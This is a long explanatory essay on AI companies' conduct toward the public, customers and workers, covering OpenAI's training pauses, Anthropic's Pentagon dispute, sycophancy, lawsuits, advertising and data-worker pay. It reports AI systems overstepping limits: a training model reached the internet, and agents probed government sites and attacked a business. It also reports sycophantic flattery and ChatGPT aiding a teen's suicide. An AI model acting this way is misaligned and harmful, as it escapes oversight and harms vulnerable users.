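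The company was also slowing work on Astra. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning roughly that the model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary safety policy, required stronger safeguards before development could continue normally, and the company followed it even though doing so was inconvenient. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing development of one of its models over cyber risks.

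OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but has given no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $185 million a day. The lost research time was surely worth far more than the investigation cost, but work on products for customers continued throughout.

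Astra's delay was short. The model was on the market by 11 September, and so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. With computing that scarce, OpenAI may have recovered part of the cost of a pause in training, if it could use the idle chips to serve customers.

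The second pause was broader. On 20 September a model in training reached the public internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. The company stopped that training run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

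OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days of suspension from the original incident, but Condon dates the general halt to 25 September, which would make it about six days. OpenAI may have given up more through the changes that followed than through the pause, because it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

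No government ordered either pause, and Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, did not join in either. It said when OpenAI announced the August measures that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Altman wanted other companies to slow down too, but one difficulty is the risk of antitrust suits like the one subscribers filed a week after that became public.

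OpenAI paused alone and did not obviously suffer. Mowshowitz thinks it gained ground on Anthropic in that same quarter, partly because of Astra. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers in the third quarter were using models that OpenAI had mostly trained before the pauses. Any loss from delayed training would show up in later models.

OpenAI also needed to act because it had just had two embarrassing failures of control and lawmakers were demanding that AI companies slow down. A third failure could have harmed it far more than a few weeks' delay. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that the important thing is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard, however long the delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also quotes a more skeptical expert, Freedman, who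 expects market pressure to influence how long such efforts last.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, is different because the company knew beforehand that refusing would give it a powerful enemy.

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to require AI companies to permit "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

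The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's sales were then running at $14 billion a year, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so losing the contract would cost it at most about 0.7% of its annual revenue. If the dispute had ended there, it would have been another gesture that cost the company little.

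The government's response put considerably more of Anthropic's business at risk. Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The decision also covers contractors that use Claude in the department's systems, so companies with military business have a reason to choose another supplier.

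Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. On 25 September, however, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers. The designation remains in force, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected on 20 November that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three similar pro-executive panel decisions since 2018.

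The effect on sales is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts. The company warns in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. But its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the designation. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. Anthropic might have grown even faster with the Pentagon as a customer, and a loss of several hundred million dollars would not be noticeable in figures this large.

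Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), by two professors of law and business, argues that declining government work also carries a less visible risk to a company's strategic position, because governments increasingly influence the AI market. Anthropic may have won some goodwill, especially among researchers who would not want to work on autonomous weapons. But its leaders could hardly have counted on that goodwill to make up for losing the entire federal government as a customer.

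### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic refused Hegseth in the same month it dropped the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take.

Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe by letting careless rivals take the lead. This is a serious argument, but also a very convenient one for a company to believe. Amodei had told an interviewer that month that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder.

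OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer while its rivals continued, and nobody has shown that this made the world less safe. That counts against the argument that pausing alone reduces safety, at least for short pauses. But Anthropic's old pledge had no time limit. If learning to control a model had taken two years, Anthropic would have had to wait two years, and OpenAI's short pause provides very little evidence about how that would affect a company or the industry.

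Anthropic lost some credibility through the revision but escaped an obligation that might have ruined it. The public lost an assurance that nobody could have enforced. One could defend the change as more honest, since a company that would never have kept the pledge was right to withdraw it before anyone relied on it. But anyone who argues this accepts most of what the sceptics claim.

In its prospectus eight months later, Anthropic again declined to slow down alone, though as Mowshowitz reads it, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. A prospectus is meant to attract investors, so it may understate what the founders would do. But Anthropic does warn investors in the prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks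 to humanity", and of accidents so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover them.

### Scores for voluntary commitments

Even so, Anthropic's policy was the strongest of its kind, at least in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores predate the February revision.

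The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

At least one AI company has already committed to each measure in the last column, so it is difficult to argue that these commitments are unaffordable. The largest gap is in governance, where most of the measures should be cheap. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. An auditor's salary is trivial to a company that spends billions on chips. Companies may instead be reluctant because an auditor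 or risk officer could later object to something profitable.

The wording of the policies also lets companies avoid the expensive measures. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps like pausing development. Under several policies, a company measures its risks relative to its competitors' risks, so all the companies could become less careful and still comply. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

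The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. A company with a vague policy could be careful in practice, and OpenAI's pauses went further than most such policies would require. The law may encourage vagueness, because California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published policy, and a violation is hard to prove when the policy promises nothing specific. The fine is unlikely to deter large developers, given that Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

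### Whether any company has made a costly sacrifice

Sceptics conclude from this record that AI companies do safety work only while it requires little sacrifice or is good for business, and drop it whenever it seriously interferes with building more powerful systems. They accept that many employees, and perhaps the leaders, sincerely care about safety. But they challenge others to name one occasion on which an AI company made a large sacrifice for it.

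The challenge is fair only if some possible event could meet it. Almost any responsible act earns a company a little goodwill, so requiring the company to gain nothing would exclude almost every case. A more reasonable test is whether the company expected to lose a substantial amount of money, time or market position, could have chosen otherwise, and was likely to gain clearly less than it lost.

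| Decision | Cost to the company | Freedom to choose otherwise | Benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | About 1% more computing | Yes | Reassures customers and regulators |
| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% on the work it covers | Yes, but under pressure after an attack | Protects its own systems |
| Restricted release of Mythos | Unknown | Yes | Less legal risk, and publicity |
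| OpenAI's two pauses | Up to 25 days of some training | Yes, but under pressure after two failures | Fewer incidents, less risk of regulation |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other federal business | Yes, with an offer on the table | Some goodwill |

The Pentagon dispute passes the test. Anthropic could have kept the Pentagon as a customer by changing a few lines of a contract, and it faced a deadline and a threat, but it has not backed down in the nine months since. One sceptic, writing during the dispute, expected Anthropic either to give in, at once or gradually, or to be ruined by the government. The sceptic also said in advance that there would be reason to think better of the company if the Pentagon ended the partnership at great cost to Anthropic and Anthropic survived as a leading developer. That is close to what has happened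 so far, although the cost seems to have been smaller than either side feared.

A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic was defending its power to decide how customers use its models, since a company that gives in once may have to let the government dictate its terms permanently. This could well have been part of the motive, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose to fight over surveillance and autonomous weapons after conceding so much else.

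OpenAI's pauses are only partial evidence that it will give up profit for safety. No law required them, and OpenAI lost time, which AI companies value more than money. But a company that cared only about its shareholders might also have stopped for a few weeks after its models had attacked another business. The Mythos restriction could turn out to be a better example if Anthropic ever publishes what it lost. The classifiers and the monitoring are useful precautions, but they cost too little, or protect the company too directly, to show whether it would put safety ahead of profit.

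The claim that no AI company has ever given up much for safety is therefore false, but a narrower claim survives, which is that no company has delayed building a more powerful model for long. The Pentagon dispute was about what customers may do with Claude, and it did not slow the development of the next model. Where companies did slow development, they did so for weeks, after something had gone wrong. A company would refute the sceptics completely if it left a profitable and more powerful model unbuilt for a year, with rivals close behind, because it could not yet show that the model was safe. Anthropic once promised to do that if necessary, but has since told the public and its investors that it would not do it alone.

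## Customers: engagement, advertising and young users

Anthropic's weapons filters and OpenAI's pauses mainly protected people who had no dealings with either company. Customers, by contrast, can leave a company that treats them badly, but they may not want to leave a chatbot if they enjoy conversations that harm them. Most ChatGPT users also have no subscription to cancel, since only about 5% paid, according to estimates from early 2025 cited by The Decoder.

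### How measuring approval produces flattery

Late in a chatbot's training, developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that score well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

People often like answers that agree with them, so giving approval too much weight when scoring a model's answers can favour flattery. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 1.0. The honest answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.60, if approval makes up a fifth of the total, but the flattering one scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, if approval makes up half. The change happens when approval reaches about 43% of the total, so a company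 can end up with a model that flatters users without wanting one. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through excessive praise or agreement.

Companies also measure approval when they choose between finished versions of a model. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found that by April 2025 OpenAI paid close attention to how many people came back each day or week. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

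A chatbot's user count can include both people who return because it solved a problem and people who return because they have started to depend on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, remarked that to a corporation a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user" (reprinted in Longreads, 2025).

In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how ChatGPT use relates to well-being. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. In either case, a company that measures success by visits will count some of its worst-off users among its greatest successes.

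### The release of an over-agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI later concluded that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

Employees called the leading candidate HH. It did well on automated tests, and in the A/B test users preferred its answers. Four employees told the Times that those users were also more likely to return daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand and objected. Its members thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

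Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told the Times that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no formal test for it in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI released the model HH on 25 April. The company says it had to choose between good measurements and a few experts' subjective doubts. It went with the measurements because the users who tried the model liked it, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

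The HH update was also a bad product, so its release doesn't simply show OpenAI putting profit ahead of users' welfare. Users complained immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The main consequences of the withdrawal for OpenAI seem to have been embarrassment and a few days of engineers' work.

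OpenAI faced a trade-off between correcting ChatGPT's flattery more fully and keeping a more capable model. The late-March version it restored was also too flattering, and Altman admitted publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". But that version was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. So it removed the flattery that users were mocking and left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form until the summer.

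OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good.

### Safer versions and daily use

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found that it was better at recognising mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

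Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told all staff that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month OpenAI said it had dealt with the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again, with a choice of personalities. The company describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says that people coming back to ChatGPT shows that it is useful.

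At worst, the safer model drove away enough users to slow ChatGPT's growth a little. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the HH release, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 800 million that autumn, and more than 1.2 billion in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

The number of users in visible distress is also small compared with the growth target. In a sample of conversations after the GPT-5 release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%, or 1.2 million. Even if everyone in the first group had stopped using ChatGPT, the company would have lost about a seventieth of the 5% it hoped to gain. Measures aimed at people in distress, such as detecting talk of suicide or alerting parents, should therefore have very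 little effect on growth. Making the chatbot less warm towards everyone has a larger effect, because many healthy users like the warmth. But the targeted measures may miss many people. Mental health professionals told the Times that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, and most of them would show no sign of it until a conversation had gone wrong.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

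In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family and given him practical help with suicide. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In court it argued that Raine's misuse of the platform had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

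More suits followed, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of them. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product that reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case over two deaths, Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

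Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the attorneys general of eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints against the company in two days. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that a harmful product was safe. They cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and dependence. The Times's account of HH partly supports this, because return visits did influence the choice of model, but it describes OpenAI as misreading its measurements rather than setting out to make people dependent.

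KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families' cases were still going through the San Francisco court at the start of December. Liability could work better here than for most harms from AI, because the victims are known customers and the company's records contain the full conversations. The hard part is proving causation, because OpenAI can argue that a victim was already in danger before opening the app. A jury will have to decide how much the chatbot added to that danger.

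### Advertising at OpenAI and Anthropic

At Harvard in May 2024, Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI, according to Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). His reason, quoted in Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026), was that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service.

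OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would show ads in ChatGPT, and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how they work. Since 9 February, American adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription, have seen labelled ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI matches the ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats, so someone looking for recipes may see an ad for meal kits. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI shows no ads to users it believes are under 18, and none near topics such as health or politics. Users can turn off personalisation, and those on the free tier can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

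OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday. Spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, $2 billion is about $1.70 per person a year, compared with $96 for a Go subscription. Revenue per person who sees ads is somewhat higher, because some of those users see none, but OpenAI still has a lot to gain from showing more ads or better-targeted ones. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for a result such as a purchase, so OpenAI profits when a conversation ends in a sale.

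OpenAI's main defence of ads is that they fund access for people who cannot pay. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026)). A student who would otherwise get a worse model or none may well be better off with labelled ads. The company also pledged not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust ahead of revenue, according to PPC Land. OpenAI can keep that pledge and still pursue its earlier target for daily users, because the pledge limits only efforts to increase the time people spend, not the number of people who use ChatGPT. In March OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that ads had not affected its measures of trust.

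Critics doubt that ads and answers will stay separate. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's accuracy if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue. The main concern in The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026) is the use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Abiri treats OpenAI's move to ads as proof that voluntary principles last only until they become inconvenient. That goes a little too far, because Altman had called ads a last resort and had not promised to keep them out. But he had explained clearly why they were bad for users, and OpenAI has responded with safeguards that it can change.

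Anthropic took the opposite position in *Claude is a space to think* and said that Claude would remain free of ads. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even if ads were kept separate from the answers, a company would still earn more when people spent longer with the assistant and returned more often, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also expects advertising to expand once introduced. Anthropic said it might change this policy, and that it would explain why if it did.

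Refusing to run ads costs Anthropic little. OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users when its ad revenue reached $1 billion a year. The same amount would add only about 1.5% to Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. PPC Land reports that Anthropic also built a Super Bowl advertising campaign around its position, so the refusal brings it some publicity. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google, too, had "no current plans" for ads in its Gemini app two days before OpenAI's announcement. But Google can afford to wait because it earns so much from advertising elsewhere.

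### Minors and sexual content

Romantic and sexual conversations keep people coming back for much the same reasons as flattery does. OpenAI faced this problem in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, with Replika, an AI companion app that used its technology. Some employees wanted to end Replika's access, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

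In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would lift its ban on erotic conversations for adult users of ChatGPT, with age checks and a more restrictive version for teenagers. It said it would ask a new council of outside experts how such conversations might affect users' well-being, but it announced the change before it had their answer.

Character.AI depends far more on companionship, because conversations with fictional characters are its whole product. It added protections for teenagers after families sued, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died in February 2024. In late 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chats. The company said fewer than 10% of its users had given an age under 18, but the real share was probably higher, because children lie about their age. Giving up these users is a large sacrifice for a small company, even if teenagers seldom pay. But Character.AI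 was facing lawsuits that could have cost it more, and it later agreed to settle several of them.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistakes and removed them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it could offer a version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its ordinary assistant, and the characters are a small part of Meta's business, which earns most of its revenue from advertising.

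xAI acted last and did the least in advance. Around the New Year of 2026, people used its chatbot Grok on X to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of them of children. xAI at first answered press questions with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". In January, as California's attorney general opened an investigation, it limited image generation to paying subscribers and added technical restrictions. Critics pointed out that the first of these steps charged for the abuse rather than stopping it. Most of the victims weren't customers at all.

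| Company | Who pays for the chatbot | Decision | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Individual subscribers and advertisers | Barred under-18s from open-ended chats | Under 10%, by stated age |
| Meta | Advertisers on its other services | Suspended teenagers' access to AI characters | Not known |
| xAI | Subscribers, and advertisers on X | Restricted sexualised images of real people | Not known |
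| OpenAI | Subscribers, businesses and, since 2026, advertisers | Planned erotic chats for adults and a stricter version for teenagers | Not known |

### How far the source of revenue explains the differences

A business that buys coding help wants the job done quickly and checks the bill, so it has little use for a model that adds friendly chat. An individual on a flat subscription uses more computing with every extra hour but pays no more, so the company gains only if attachment to the chatbot keeps that person from cancelling. With advertising, each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. This reasoning suggests that Anthropic has the weakest incentive to build a chatbot that people struggle to stop using, and Meta the strongest. Meta has even capped how much revenue some of its protective teams may cost it.

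The cases only partly fit this. OpenAI released HH nine months before it announced any ads, when its only consumer revenue came from subscriptions. Character.AI and xAI both sell subscriptions to people who want a companion, and the attachment these customers pay for can harm them. The absence of advertising therefore gives users only weak protection. Relying on revenue from businesses seems to protect them better, though Anthropic is the only company here that gets most of its revenue that way.

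A company's leaders also have some choice over where its revenue comes from. Anthropic had its test for sycophancy in 2022, before it had a chatbot on the market, so commercial incentives are unlikely to explain why it built the test. OpenAI did not plan to become a consumer company. After ChatGPT's unexpected success, it hired thousands of people, many from technology companies that try to keep users looking at a screen. Fidji Simo, who became its head of applications in 2025, had led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed, according to Digiday. People with that experience brought their measures of success with them, which would probably have influenced ChatGPT even if OpenAI had never sold an ad.

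OpenAI's conduct from 2026 onwards will be better evidence of how advertising affects the treatment of users than any comparison between companies, because its sources of revenue have changed while Altman has stayed in charge. The company has said it will look for "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. The closer these interactions come to the answers themselves, the more revenue it will cost OpenAI to keep its pledge that answers stay independent.

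## Employees: equity, working conditions and influence

The people who label training data for AI companies usually have little bargaining power, while leading researchers have a great deal. These differences explain much of how AI companies treat the people who work for them. Bargaining power also gives a small, well-paid group some influence over what the companies do.

### Pay for researchers and for data workers

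Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth $232 billion when the company listed (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages nearly $44 million each, though early employees probably hold far more than recent ones. Each of the seven co-founders reportedly sold about $280 million of stock in the offering (Novaknown, 2026, *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened*).

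The people who prepare the data earn much less. A model learns to write an autopsy report from thousands of examples that people have sorted and annotated, as Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) explains. Other data workers grade a model's answers, or read violent and sexual text to help train a filter to recognise it. Many of them work for contractors rather than for the AI company.

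The Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer, so these figures could be worse than the industry average.

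Pay is lower still in poorer countries. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work, which Sama said also had to cover supervisors, benefits and other costs. Some of the workers said the material had left them mentally scarred. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) still described Kenyan data workers as underpaid, though some had formed a Data Labelers Association to fight for better terms.

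Complaints concern surveillance as well as low pay. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026) covers an accusation that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, spied on its trainers.

Contract work can also pay very well. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to train and grade models in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). That is about 27 times the median in the union's survey. AI companies seem to pay for scarce skills, and people who can do only the more common tasks are easy to replace. In September 2025 xAI dismissed about 500 data annotators, roughly a third of the team, while hiring more specialists, according to Business Insider.

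### What better terms would cost

A raise from $15 to $25 an hour would cost $15,080 a year for a worker with 29 paid hours a week. If the employer also contributed $8,000 to health insurance, the total would be about $23,000. AI companies don't publish how many people do this work for them, but raising pay and benefits for 10,000 workers would cost about $230 million a year. That is about 0.07% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion, or about a third of 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Even for 100,000 workers, the cost would be about 0.7% of Alphabet's revenue.

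Raising the pay of Sama's Kenyan workers would have cost little. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total, which pays for about 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. An extra $2 an hour would have at least doubled every worker's take-home pay, at a total cost of about $32,000.

So the expense can't be preventing better terms. More likely, terms stay poor because an AI company sees a contractor's price but not the workers' wages, and contractors compete to offer the lowest price. Paying the contractor more might not help workers unless the contract also set a minimum wage. *AI’s Dark Secrets* (2026), an essay in The Cairo Review of Global Affairs, argues that multinational companies should be accountable for data workers' well-being wherever they live.

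Some improvements for workers might pay for themselves. In the American survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, and more than half of those with a target time said it was often too short to do the task accurately. If their mistakes make models worse, a company that allowed more time would get a better product. But a raise for an accurate worker who is easy to replace only transfers money from shareholders to workers, so an instrumental stakeholder policy gives no reason for it.

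### OpenAI's exit agreements

High pay can also make employees vulnerable, because much of it comes as shares that they may not be able to sell for years. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

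Altman apologised almost at once, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. But Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

Nobody knows how many people the threat kept quiet. It would be stronger today because OpenAI's valuation has risen more than tenfold since early 2024, though new shares have diluted the old ones. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had also used some non-disparagement agreements and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

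### Legal protection for reporting dangers

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" the public about AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them came from legal acts.

A California law in force since January 2026 bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and keep them informed of its response.

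The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so contractors and engineers on other teams would have to rely on older laws. It also doesn't cover talking to journalists, which is how the public learned of OpenAI's exit agreements. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

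### Employees as "superstakeholders"

Protection of this kind helps only if employees want to object. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), the Harvard Law Review chapter that blamed staff and Microsoft for OpenAI's drift towards profit, suggests they may not want to because they own valuable shares. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to protect their missions from shareholders, but they also gave shares to the employees and suppliers they depended on most. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any investor does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving.

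Young companies pay employees in shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. Employees who receive only a salary want a stable employer and have little to gain from risky decisions. Shares make risk more attractive because employees receive part of any gains and can quickly find another job if the company fails. In most industries, staff have a reason to resist the pursuit of profit because they fear layoffs and wage cuts, but good AI researchers have little to fear from either.

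If a safety delay lowered Anthropic's share price by 1%, an employee with the average holding would lose about $440,000, and one with $1 million in shares would lose $10,000. Both would still gain overall if the delay prevented an accident that would have lowered the price more, so owning shares doesn't give employees a reason to oppose every precaution. Like other shareholders, they have the least financial reason to support precautions that mainly protect other people.

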